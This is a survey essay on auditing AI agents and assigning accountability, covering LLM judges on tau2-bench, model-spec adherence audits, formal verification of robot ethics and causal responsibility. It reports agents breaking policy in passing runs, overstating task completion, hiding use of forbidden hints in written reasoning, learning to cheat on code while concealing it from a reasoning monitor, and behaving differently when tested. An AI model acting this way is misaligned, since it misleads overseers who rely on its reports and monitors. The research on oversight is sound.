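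Agreement between judges and people is worse when the judge has to follow rules through a long trace. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with people on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The judges agreed well with people on concrete questions, such as which files the agent had read, but had trouble judging whether the agent had followed its instructions from start to finish. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of three recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 30 runs from one benchmark, two people had a kappa of 0.52 with each other, while the committee's kappa with the people's final verdicts was 0.14. The committee found only one of the five violations that people had found, which is a poor result, though a sample with so few violations gives only a rough estimate.

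*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Their agreement on whether the agent had complied with the company's policy had a kappa of only 0.31, even after a meeting to align their criteria. They settled their differences in a further meeting. A GPT-4.1 mini judge then matched about 67% of the final labels, slightly less than the roughly 69% it would have matched by always answering "compliant".

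The judge gave the same verdict 98% of the time when it assessed a conversation twice, but a consistent judge can repeat the same mistake. It passed all 11 of the labelled conversations in which the agent changed the database when it should have refused, for instance by cancelling a booking that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of them. Im also gave it the policy, which made it stricter but no better at distinguishing correct conversations from incorrect ones. With the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct in every respect.

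Im also tried a fixed check with no language model, based only on whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. It necessarily caught all 11, because Im had defined the group as wrong decisions that involved an unexpected change. Of all 53 conversations where the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database, the check caught 24, while GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34.

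If two people who have read the same policy disagree this often, a better judge won't solve the problem, because there is no settled verdict for it to match. Someone has to make the policy more specific first. Im and the second annotator did so by judging only the final state and ignoring mistakes the agent later corrected. They then agreed more often, but they were also applying a different norm.

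### Judging an agent by the final state of the database

Tau2-bench's own score also depends on the end result. For each task, the benchmark stores the correct final database and compares it with the one the agent leaves behind. This comparison takes little compute, gives the same answer every time and caught all 11 forbidden changes. However, an agent can reach the correct final state by breaking rules along the way, which the comparison would not detect.

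If an airline's policy requires an agent to check a ticket's fare class before cancelling it, an agent that skips the check will still leave the database in the right state whenever the ticket happens to be cancellable. *PolicyGuide* (2026) calls this a near miss. In runs that passed tau2-bench's tests, a standard agent design had skipped at least one required lookup before 25% of its changes to the airline database and 48% of its changes to the shop database. *PolicyGuide*'s method reduced these figures to 16% and 35%.

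Some hidden violations matter less. In runs with a perfect score, *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found agents that broke the rules by sending a message and making a tool call in the same turn, or by doing sums themselves instead of using the calculator tool. One agent correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507. It broke the rule, but the customer lost nothing, so a count of violations alone would exaggerate the harm.

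*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for violations in successful runs by three models on the older tau-bench. Besides the agent's actions, it checked whether the agent described the policy correctly, reported data accurately and did what it claimed to have done. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the successes contained at least one violation. Counting only successes without violations also changed the ranking of the models. But the judge was GPT-5, also one of the models tested, and the violations included poor service, such as leaving a customer's question unanswered. The figures are therefore better evidence that final-state scores miss a lot than of how often agents break policy.

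Final-state scoring can also be unfair to the agent. Cao and colleagues found tasks whose definitions left out legitimate ways of solving them. They also found agents that succeeded only because the simulated customer behaved oddly.

Two newer benchmarks add checks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the changes an agent may make in each task, so it can detect an agent that completes the task but also changes something else. It ignores actions that only read data, so an agent that looked through a private calendar without changing it would pass. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) adds a question about the agent's final message in 30 of its cases. One of these questions is whether the agent revealed a hotel's confidential classification, which comparing databases could not show.

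### How far models follow their developers' published rules

Developers also publish norms for the models themselves, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. *SpecEval* (2025) presents itself as the first systematic audit of models against such documents. It turns each document into test cases and uses language models to score the answers.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, a paper from 2026, splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An auditing agent then holds long conversations with each model to try to provoke violations. The violation rate on the constitution fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and the rate on the Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. Both companies have since released newer models. The figures let readers compare generations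 of one company's models, but not one company with the other, because the two documents make different demands. They also don't estimate violation rates in ordinary use, because the agent was trying to provoke violations.

Splitting a document into separate statements suits some documents better than others. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a blog post by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules, each with a specific authority, and the constitution as more an account of what makes Claude what it is. A passage about character probably loses more than a rule does when an evaluator turns it into a yes-or-no question.

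Some of the measured violation rate may come from flaws in the rules themselves. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one principle off against another, and they found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the specification. If two principles require opposite answers, an evaluator who checks them separately will record a violation whatever the model does.

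The verdict can also depend on how the judge reads a rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models judged responses under 56 rules, with instructions to read the rules in different ways, as lawyers do with statutes. For some responses, a narrow reading and a broad one gave opposite verdicts. Without these instructions, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but they leaned towards the narrow one on some rules and disagreed with each other on many. If the choice of reading changes the verdict on 5% of responses, a fall in the violation rate from 4% to 2% could be due entirely to a change of judge.

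*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests adding human decisions about particular cases to a constitution, much as court rulings supplement a statute. Evaluators could then test a judge on the decided cases before trusting it with new ones. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how far their models follow their specifications. Such a report would be easier to interpret if it named the judge and the version of the specification, and gave the share of verdicts on which several judges disagreed. Anthropic points out that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, so its conduct in a test may differ from its conduct in use.

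## Whether correct behaviour shows correct reasoning

A language model that follows its rules only when it detects a test can get the same test results as one that always follows them. The hospital's delivery robot is a simpler case. Suppose it opened 10,000 bedroom doors last year with its camera off every time. An electrician may have fitted a relay that cuts the camera's power whenever a door opens, or the robot's software may have checked the privacy policy at each door and switched the camera off because the policy required it. The privacy officer would find the same clean record in both cases.

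### Matching a norm and acting on it

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, summarise a classification of machines that the philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006:

- Ethical impact agents do little reasoning, but people use them for ethical reasons. An example is a fitness tracker that may improve its owner's health.
- Implicit ethical agents make ethical decisions because of how somebody designed them, without considering what is right.
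- Explicit ethical agents consider right and wrong as part of deciding what to do.
- Full moral agents can also decide for themselves what counts as right and wrong.

The robot with the relay is an implicit ethical agent, and the robot that consults the policy is an explicit one. Moor expects explicit agents to be able to justify their choices, as Dennis and Fisher note in their 2018 survey. The officer can therefore ask the second robot why it switched the camera off.

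Immanuel Kant distinguished acting in accordance with duty from acting from duty. His example is a shopkeeper who charges inexperienced customers the same price as everyone else. If the shopkeeper does this only to protect the shop's reputation, the pricing accords with the duty of honesty but has no moral worth, because duty was not the motive. Moor's distinction concerns whether a norm plays a part in the decision, and Kant's the motive for following it. The shopkeeper may think about honesty every day and still be honest purely for profit. Likewise, a robot could consult the privacy policy at every door only because its training rewarded clean audits.

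Kant doubted that experience could ever prove that somebody acted from duty, so the officer has little hope of proving from a log that the robot did. The officer could more realistically ask whether the policy influenced the robot's decisions at all.

### How many rules fit one log

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke then defines a rival to addition called "quus":

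x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum this person has ever done fits both "plus" and "quus", so their past answers don't show which rule they were following. But the two rules give different answers for 68 and 57: "plus" gives 125 and "quus" gives 5.

The same is true of the robot's log, and for a simple robot one can count the rules that fit. Suppose its choice to turn the camera on or off depends only on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the room is occupied and whether a nurse is nearby, which gives 1,024 possible situations. If the log covers 1,000 of them, the robot might do either thing in each of the remaining 24. So 2²⁴ rules, almost 17 million, fit the log perfectly.

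Most of these rules are as odd as quus, and nobody would take them seriously, but a few have a plausible cause. If a nurse was nearby at every logged door, the robot may have learned "camera off when a nurse is near" instead of "camera off when a patient is in the room". The officer can rule this out by testing the robot with no nurse around, but other rules will still fit the results. Sifakis notes in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (September 2026) that one failed test can refute a claim about a system's behaviour, but passing a finite set of tests cannot prove it for all cases.

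Sifakis notes that an automated driving system that can get through a complex junction may still fail at a simpler one, and cites simulation experiments in which success in harder cases did not reliably predict success in easier ones. Engineers often assume that a system that copes with a hard case will also cope with an easier one, but that assumption is reasonable for a competent human driver, not for these systems.

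The officer could read the robot's program to work out what it will do in the 24 unseen situations. Kripke's objection is that a real machine can break down, and that whether an output is a fault depends on what the designer meant the machine to do. If the officer finds a line of code that turns the camera on when the battery is low, for example, she cannot tell from the code whether it is a mistake or a deliberate exception. This matters less for an audit than it does for Kripke, because the officer compares the robot with the hospital's norm and not with the programmer's intentions. The harder practical problem is that some programs have no line of code that corresponds to a behaviour in this way.

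### The moral Turing test

One proposal is to adapt Alan Turing's test for whether machines think. In the moral Turing test, which Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed in 2000, a judge questions a human and a machine about morality, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Allen and colleagues had reservations about the test.

Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued against the moral Turing test in 2016. They think imitation is the wrong basis for a moral test, even if the judge evaluates actions in realistic scenarios rather than conversation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by giving acceptable answers that it reached through bad reasoning. Imitation also sets the wrong standard for a machine that could do better than a person. For example, a care robot that can hear a faint call for help from two rooms away would reveal that it is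 a machine by responding, so it would do better in the test by ignoring the call.

Arnold and Scheutz would replace the test with verification. Designers would build a transparent reasoning process that reliably predicts how the system will act, and evaluators would check that process.

*The Moral Turing Test* (2024) defends the moral Turing test as a sufficient test of whether an AI acts morally, so a machine that fails might still be moral. A supporter can add that people also judge one another mostly by what they say and do. Sifakis's example of a driving test suggests a reply. The examiner sees only a short drive, but assumes that a human candidate understands the traffic rules, has a general picture of the world and can make ethical judgements in situations the test did not include. The short drive is enough only because of those assumptions, which nobody has established for the machine.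 Antipov's *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing* (2025) finds that imitation and the lack of understanding remain problems for modified versions of the test too.

### Proving something about an agent's choices

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their collaborators have worked on this kind of verification for more than a decade. Their 2013 paper, *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, covers machines in which one component controls the motors and a separate program makes the decisions using beliefs, goals and plans. A "belief" here is an entry in the program's store of information, and it may be false.

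Ideally, an engineer would prove □¬bad, where □ means "always", to show that nothing bad ever happens. That would require an accurate model of the world. Dennis and colleagues instead prove □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". The agent may still cause harm because of a false belief, but it never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. They accept that this guarantee covers the system's decisions and not their external effects.

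A program called a model checker produces the proof by exploring every possible run of the decision-making program. It gives that program every combination of inputs, so the result does not depend on how the world behaves.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues combined such a proof with an experiment. They used two small humanoid NAO robots, one of which played a human. The 3 by 2.5 metre arena contained a dangerous object, A, and a safe one, B. About once a second, the other robot simulated its options and predicted how close each would bring the human and itself to danger. It then chose by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans first, then to obey them, then to protect itself. The laws have known faults, but the researchers chose them as a simple test case. If every option endangered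 the human, the robot also considered three points at which it could step into the human's path.

| What the trial tested | Where the human was going | The robot's goal | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting itself | nowhere | A, by its own choice | went to B |
| Obeying despite danger | nowhere | A, on the human's orders | went to A |
| Protecting the human | A | B, by its own choice | stopped the human, then went to B |
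| Protecting the human before obeying | A | A, on the human's orders | stopped the human, then went to A |
| An extra rule: prefer points that leave more waiting time | A | B, by its own choice | stopped the human closer to A, then went to B |

The robot followed the laws in all five trials. Bremner and colleagues report one run of each trial and describe it as representative of several. The first trial would look like a failure from the robot's movements alone, because its goal was A and it walked to B. But the robot also logged its beliefs, the rule it applied and the result of each comparison, so a reader can see that it rejected A as dangerous to itself.

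The proof covers only the module that compares the options. Bremner and colleagues checked, for instance, that the module picks an option that takes the robot further from where the human ordered it to go only if the alternative would have put the human in more danger. With two options, the model had 1,192 states and each check took less than a minute. With three, they gave up after a week. They then added assumptions about the comparisons, such as that if option 1 is safer than option 2, and 2 is safer than 3, then 1 is safer than 3. The model still had 1.7 million states, and each check took about three days.

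The model checker was run with three options, which was considered enough because the robot generates three interception points. In the rescue trials, however, the module compared five options, since A and B were still available. The result probably extends to five, but that needs a further argument because the model checker did not examine that case.

Bremner and colleagues say that although nobody can prove that a robot always does the right thing, one can prove that its actions are "taken for the right reasons". This is true in the limited sense that the robot's choice follows from its beliefs according to the required order of priorities. Moor's explicit agents need this, but it has nothing to do with acting from duty in Kant's sense.

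### What the proof leaves open

The comparisons came from the simulation, which assumed that a human walks in a straight line towards an object and stops when the robot comes within half a metre, though a hospital patient might do neither. The proof shows only that the robot chooses correctly given the predictions, not that the predictions are accurate. Dennis and Fisher's survey describes the same weakness in an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed to veto unlawful attacks. Their case studies supplied the governor with accurate information about the target, which is hard to get in a war.

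An earlier study shows that correct choices can still lead to bad outcomes. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) modelled a robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could save one by getting in the way. The model checker confirmed that the robot's ethical module ranked outcomes as intended. The module selected an action that it predicted would leave a human in the hole only if every other action would have done so too.

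The second human still fell into the hole in 71.8% of cases. The robot's first move was always to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. An auditor who read only the log of its choices would find nothing wrong, because each choice was the best available at the time. But the module looked only one action ahead, so it did not foresee that an early move would rule out a later rescue.

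The model also matched the behaviour of physical robots poorly. In earlier trials with real robots, the robot saved at least one of two "humans" in about 58% of runs and both in 9%, whereas in the grid model it always saved the first. Dennis and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to their cruder environment, in which the robot could reach any square in a single step.

A proof can also show that an agent follows the wrong rule. Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper describes a smart home that was supposed to evacuate people from a fire at night. The home followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must never be the means to a good one. The designers gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, because lighting uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10.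 The total was positive, but people needed the lights to see their way out. This made the bad consequence a means to the good one, so the home did not evacuate anyone.

The software had applied the doctrine correctly. The designers had not seen what the doctrine implied for their example, and Dennis and Fisher think that many people asked to approve the rules would have missed it too. The team could not agree on a solution at the time. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a later effect of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the rescue. They recommend separately checking the rules against specific scenarios, such as "in a fire, the house always evacuates, day or night". That check would have exposed this mistake, but only if somebody had thought of the scenario.

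Even a short formula can contain a mistake. Bremner and colleagues define a symbol for "is better for the human than", but their printed formula for Asimov's first law reverses the two options, so it requires that the chosen option is never the better one for the human. This is presumably a misprint, because the explanation beside it is correct and the robot's program would have failed the printed version. If an auditor copied the formula into a monitor, the monitor would report a violation whenever the robot chose the better option for the human.

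Learned systems are the hardest for this method, because many of them have no explicit rules to check. Dennis and Fisher say that formally verifying the ethics of purely learned systems may be beyond current methods. They recommend testing those systems instead, but testing again leaves some cases unseen. They are more hopeful about systems that learn rules and then store them in symbols that people can read. A proof about an agent can also stop holding if the agent keeps learning. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, therefore proposes that agents check their own behaviour against stated rules while they run, and correct it when a check fails.

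A trace is useful even when there is a proof. Bremner and colleagues mention monitors that detect when the proof's assumptions are false. The hospital could check its logs in the same way. If a patient kept walking although the robot was in the way, the designers' assumptions did not hold, and the officer should not rely on their guarantee for that night.

### Reasons that language models write down

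Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This text may not reflect what determined the action, even though it looks like the inspectable process that Arnold and Scheutz wanted.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. One of the hints told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude acknowledged using that hint 41% of the time and R1 19%, so an auditor who relied on the written reasoning would usually have missed the use of forbidden information.

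Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it could see only the actions. But when training heavily penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the monitored model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

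Developers have since replaced the models in both experiments, so the percentages are out of date. More recently, *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) found that agents overstate how often they finish tasks, but this finding concerns agents' claims about their results rather than their reasons.

An auditor should therefore give some of a model's stated reasons more weight than others. "Nobody will check this file" justifies an investigation, but "I am following the privacy policy" is weak evidence of how the model reasoned, because it could write that whatever had determined its choice. The experiment with hints also suggests a better test than reading the reasons. The hospital could run the same scenario twice, once with a nurse nearby and once without. If the robot turns its camera off only when the nurse is there but cites the privacy policy both times, the policy does not explain the difference.

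### Whether the reasoning matters

Some people who build such robots require much less of them than moral understanding. Alan Winfield, who worked on the experiments with the hole and with the NAO robots, wrote on Robohub that the early robots were not ethical in any sense an ethicist might accept, but that "even minimally ethical robots could be useful". Winfield told the magazine Elektor that a robot programmed to behave ethically can count as ethical even though, unlike an adult human, it cannot choose to behave otherwise.

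On this view, accountability requires the machine to behave reliably, but only the people who answer for it need to understand why it should behave that way. A patient wants the camera off and may not care whether the robot knows why. The hospital has to answer for the robot whether or not the robot knows.

Sifakis agrees that responsibility stays with people and organisations, but rejects the idea that good behaviour is enough for trust. He distinguishes representing a norm from preventing its violation. An agent may store the rule "do not film patients" and film one anyway because another goal has priority. Sifakis writes this case as does(x, a) ∧ knows(x, ¬may(x, a)), meaning that agent x does a although it has stored the knowledge that a is not permitted. A relay can also make filming impossible for a robot that has no such rule. The relay does not show that the robot recognises the ban,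 and if the relay fails, that is a technical fault, not an ethical decision by the robot.

For a norm as narrow as "camera off when a bedroom door opens", the hospital should prefer the relay. An engineer can test it in an afternoon, and it works whatever the robot's software does. With only 1,024 possible situations, the hospital could test the robot in all of them. Knowing the robot's reasoning would then add little to predictions of what it will do, as long as nothing else affects its choice.

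Reasoning matters more when the norm is broad or the situations are too varied to list. No relay can detect every intrusion on privacy, so the hospital has to rely on how the robot will decide in cases nobody has tested. A relay can also prevent the right action, such as using the camera to find a patient who has collapsed behind the door. Reasons also matter for blame and excuse, even if they don't change what happened.

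The two approaches can work together if the hospital logs both door openings and the commands that the relay blocks. A robot that tried to film patients 400 times and never succeeded has the same record of door openings as one that never tried, but it is much more dangerous if the relay fails.

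## From a violated norm to an account and a judgement

Suppose the relay fails one night and the robot films the patient in room 12. The log and the privacy policy support the verdict "violated", but the officer still has to work out who should be held accountable. It could be the robot's supplier, the electrician who fitted the relay or the manager who cancelled its inspections.

A party may also have to answer for an outcome when it has violated no norm. Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, discuss a lender whose mortgage approval algorithm does not use race but still rejects worthy black applicants. A regulator investigates and finds that the lender broke no fair-lending norm, was not negligent and did not foresee the result. The lender is accountable, because it had to explain the outcome, but it is not to blame. The regulator can still close the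 loophole in the norm, or require lenders to monitor outcomes and report them every quarter.

### Information, debate and judgement

Cranefield and Oren adopt a division of the accountability process into three phases from Thomas Schillemans, who reviewed research on public accountability:

1. **Information.** The accountor reports on its conduct.
2. **Debate.** The accountee assesses the report and asks for more, and the accountor answers and defends what it did.
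3. **Judgement.** The accountee reaches a conclusion and decides whether to impose a sanction.

The process takes time, so somebody has to decide when to start it. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport, a passenger has no grounds to complain about a trip of 25 minutes, even if 20 was possible. At 31 minutes the passenger could demand an explanation, but doing so is probably worth the trouble only if they missed an expensive flight.

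Besides sanctions, Cranefield and Oren list redress, compensation and measures to prevent a repeat. In the case of the filmed patient, the hospital could fine the supplier, delete the footage, pay the patient and have the relay inspected every month.

### A failed delivery in which no robot broke a norm

The debate phase matters most when the first report does not explain the failure. In the earthquake scenario, the supply robot first lost an hour when it gave way to a robot rescuing casualties and took a longer route. It then met the obstacle missing from its two-hour-old map and waited several more hours for another robot to clear it. The wounded people who needed the supplies became much worse.

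The operator first asks the supply robot why it did not take the direct route. It replies that the rescue robot was in the way, and the rescue robot confirms that it was on a high-priority mission. The operator accepts this, then asks why the supply robot did not request an aerial survey. The mission's priority was high enough for a survey, but the map was too recent.

A monitor would have found no violation. The operator nevertheless lowers the age limit for maps, sends a large drone with the supplies, and tells the mapping drones to fly more often and postpone their maintenance checks.

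That last order backfires when several mapping drones stop working a few days later, and the operator's supervisor asks the operator for an account. The supervisor learns that the operator never consulted a maintenance technician, and introduces a norm that requires this. The operator, who was the accountee in the first inquiry, is now the accountor. The scenario is invented, so it illustrates the process but does not test whether the process works better than an ordinary incident review.

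### Expectations, roles and dialogue

Researchers disagree about what a group of agents needs before its members can hold one another to account. In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems*, Chopra and Singh start from norms and argue that a party is accountable to those who have legitimate expectations about its conduct. For example, a patient can expect a hospital to keep medical records private, and so is entitled to demand an explanation if they leak.

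On this view, a log is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. The hospital must answer for the leak even if nobody can trace the attacker. If Alice gets Bob to do something forbidden on her behalf, she remains accountable even if a log records Bob's actions perfectly.

Accountability also differs from liability to a penalty. Chopra and Singh imagine a nurse who may not give a controlled drug without a prescription and would lose a bonus for doing so. If accountability meant only facing the penalty, the nurse could give up the bonus and owe no explanation. If the nurse gave the drug to save a dying patient, colleagues might praise the decision, but the nurse would still have to account for it.

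Chopra and Singh apply their approach to a study of patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital. The emergency department transferred patients with incomplete laboratory work, and its charge nurse did not think the department had to ensure that patients arrived well cared for. Chopra and Singh would have the department commit to completing this work. Since overload is a legitimate reason for failing to do so, they would also give staff the power to decline assignments beyond their capacity. They accept that stating a duty does not ensure that anyone fulfils it.

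*Computational Accountability and Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Baldoni, Baroglio and Micalizio, 2017) sets out five principles for designing organisations so that the accountable party is always identifiable. Agents interact within an organisation, join it by taking on a role, and know the role's powers beforehand. They answer only for goals they have explicitly accepted, and they can state what they need to achieve them.

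In their example, a worker on a house under construction prepares a wall with dark filler left over from another job, and the painter then lacks the materials to paint it white at the agreed price. Without further agreements, it is hard to say who is accountable. Under the fifth principle, the painter would have asked for a white wall in advance, and the organisation would have added this requirement to the first worker's task. Once that worker had accepted it, using the dark filler would have been a clear breach.

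The principle is hard on an agent with poor foresight. If an agent accepts an impossible goal and asks for the wrong provisions, Baldoni and colleagues hold it accountable for the failure, because it declared the goal possible. To avoid being held accountable in this way, a delivery robot would need to ask for a long list of provisions, including working lifts and unlocked doors.

A later paper by Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, *Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (2021), defines an account as a sequence of events relevant to a task. On a yoghurt production line, for example, a machine must fill each cup before it puts the lid on. The account "lid on, cup filled" reveals a fault because the events are in the wrong order. An agreement specifies who may request such an account, from whom, about which task and under what condition. Accounts are meant more for recovery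 than for punishment. If a fallen tree blocks the only road to a parcel's recipient, a sanction will not clear the road, but an account can reach another agent able to deal with the tree.

Cranefield and Oren consider this a sound way to implement the information phase, but think norms and commitments capture only part of accountability. A single list of events is enough if the agents share a view of the task. In the earthquake example, the operator would not have learned about the age limit for maps from the list "met obstacle, waited, delivered". An earlier paper by Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, therefore also requires an accountable agent to argue about its beliefs, plans and norms, and to change its own reasoning afterwards.

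Chopra and Singh could answer that a duty to reply to questions is itself a norm, and Cranefield and Oren count answerability among the norms of accountability. The disagreement is then about whether a robot can explain itself as the norm requires, since it needs software that can construct the explanation. Cranefield and Oren offer a research agenda for such software, while Baldoni and colleagues have a working implementation of the simpler kind of account.

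### Whether the violation made a difference

All these approaches need a way to connect an agent's conduct with the outcome. Kacianka and colleagues hold that an agent can be accountable only for effects that it caused, and they use structural causal models to identify those effects. Such a model has background variables, whose values are given, and other variables, each with a function that computes its value from the rest. To work out what would have happened otherwise, an analyst keeps the background variables as they were, sets one of the other variables to a different value and recomputes everything that depends on it.

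They illustrate this with a story from the Roman historian Livy. The commander Titus Manlius executed his son for leaving his post to duel an enemy who had insulted him. The son's reaction made the difference, because if the analyst keeps the insults but sets "the son reacted" to false, there is no duel and no breach of discipline.

The hospital's case is less simple if two machines are involved. Suppose the delivery robot must reach the pharmacy by 02:05 to collect a painkiller for room 9. It stops to recharge without permission and arrives at 02:20. The dispensing machine fills orders in the sequence it receives them, as its rules require, and has the medicine ready at 02:30. The trip to the room takes five minutes. Write R for the robot's arrival at the pharmacy, P for the time the medicine is ready and D for the delivery:

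D = max(R, P) + 5 minutes

The patient's previous dose wears off at 02:30, and the new one arrives at 02:35. The table shows what would have happened if either machine, or both, had been ready at 02:05. The last column shows the same for a dose that wears off at 02:15.

| | R | P | D | In pain, if the dose lasts until 02:30? | In pain, if it lasts until 02:15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 02:20 | 02:30 | 02:35 | yes | yes |
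| Robot on time | 02:05 | 02:30 | 02:35 | yes | yes |
| Medicine on time | 02:20 | 02:05 | 02:25 | no | yes |
| Both on time | 02:05 | 02:05 | 02:10 | no | no |

The log shows one violation, by the robot. But if the dose lasts until 02:30, the patient would have been in pain anyway. The dispensing machine's delay caused the pain, although the machine broke no rule.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, present an audit system that reports separately whether an agent had a duty, whether it breached the duty, whether the breach contributed to the outcome and what harm resulted. The system finds an agent culpable only if it breached a duty and the breach contributed to the outcome, so here it would find neither machine culpable. The hospital should still let urgent orders jump the queue. It should also deal with the unauthorised recharging, because on another night the medicine may be ready on time.

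If the dose wears off at 02:15, correcting either machine alone changes nothing. Asking of each one "would the harm have happened anyway?" then clears both, although the patient would have been fine if both had been on time. Du and Chen avoid this by grading responsibility, using a measure that Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern developed:

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

X is a minimal set of events whose change would have prevented the harm, and W is the set of other events that the analyst has to hold at their actual values for that change to prevent it. With the 02:15 dose, X contains both delays and W is empty, so each machine has a responsibility of 1/2. With the 02:30 dose, X contains only the late medicine, so the dispensing machine has a responsibility of 1 and the robot 0. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to one.

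These results depend on the formula, which is not in the log. Suppose the dispensing machine starts only when the robot arrives, and then takes ten minutes. The recorded times fit this equally well, since ten minutes after 02:20 is 02:30. But a punctual robot would have had the medicine at 02:15 and delivered it at 02:20, before the 02:30 dose wore off. The same log would then show a violation that did cause the pain. This is why *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) denies that accountability is a "trace property", one that can be decided from a record of events alone. To choose between the two models, the officer needs the dispensing machine's manual, or logs from nights when the robot arrived at other times.

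Du and Chen test each suspected cause by running the events again without it. The result is exact only if the software can repeat its behaviour exactly, and complete only if the agents influence one another solely through recorded messages. In groups of language models solving school mathematics problems, their system cut a language-model judge's error to roughly a third. It also assigned responsibility correctly in accident scenarios that the researchers had built with a known answer. However, the researchers already knew how the parts of those scenarios affect one another, which the officer has to find out.

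### Ability, knowledge and excuse

Causing harm is not enough for blame. Baldoni and colleagues also require that the agent can reason and tell right from wrong, and that it had a reasonable opportunity to act otherwise. Kacianka and colleagues give the example of a driver who loses consciousness and causes an accident. They consider the driver neither responsible nor accountable, but ruling out accountability goes too far if it includes having to explain oneself. Somebody should at least ask whether the driver had fainted at the wheel before.

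Agents involved in the same event can also differ in ability. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers how to divide responsibility between two self-driving cars that approach a junction in snow, given what each was able to do. If one car could no longer stop, only the other had a choice at the junction, but the first car's owner may still have to explain why it was being used in snow.

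How much an agent must have known depends on the standard. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts an intention standard, which requires a free choice and actual knowledge of the facts, with a negligence standard, which requires only that the agent caused the damage and that the consequences were reasonably foreseeable. If the order for room 9 was not marked urgent, the robot's supplier has a good excuse under the intention standard. Under the negligence standard, the officer can reply that anyone who builds hospital robots should foresee that medicine may be urgent.

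Excuses based on bad luck need a limit, or they would cover every failure. Cranefield and Oren suggest using best practice to set that limit. A city that builds its storm drains for the kind of rain that comes once in 20 years can defend its decision after a once-in-a-century flood if other cities build to the same standard. They leave open whether best practice is just a set of norms or also needs supporting evidence, and how it should change after each inquiry.

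People sometimes let fault affect their judgement of cause. Kacianka and colleagues describe experiments by Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann in which gardeners had instructions about which fertiliser to use, and some plants died. When asked what caused the deaths, participants mostly picked the gardener who had broken the instructions. They picked that gardener more often if the breach was deliberate than if it was accidental, although the effect on the plants was the same. A panel that is asked what caused the pain in room 9 might therefore name the robot because the robot broke a rule. The officer should ask about the breach and the cause separately.

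### The problem of many hands

When many people or machines contribute to an outcome, it can be impossible to say who was responsible for it, sometimes because the record is incomplete. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), an agent delegates a task to a second agent, which uses another company's software to call an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call but not who started the task.

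A complete chain would fix the record but might not settle who was responsible. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that an agent coordinating others has authority over them but can see little of their reasoning, while each of the others controls its own step without knowing the wider context. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some outcomes have no single point of failure, because the behaviour arises only when the agents interact.

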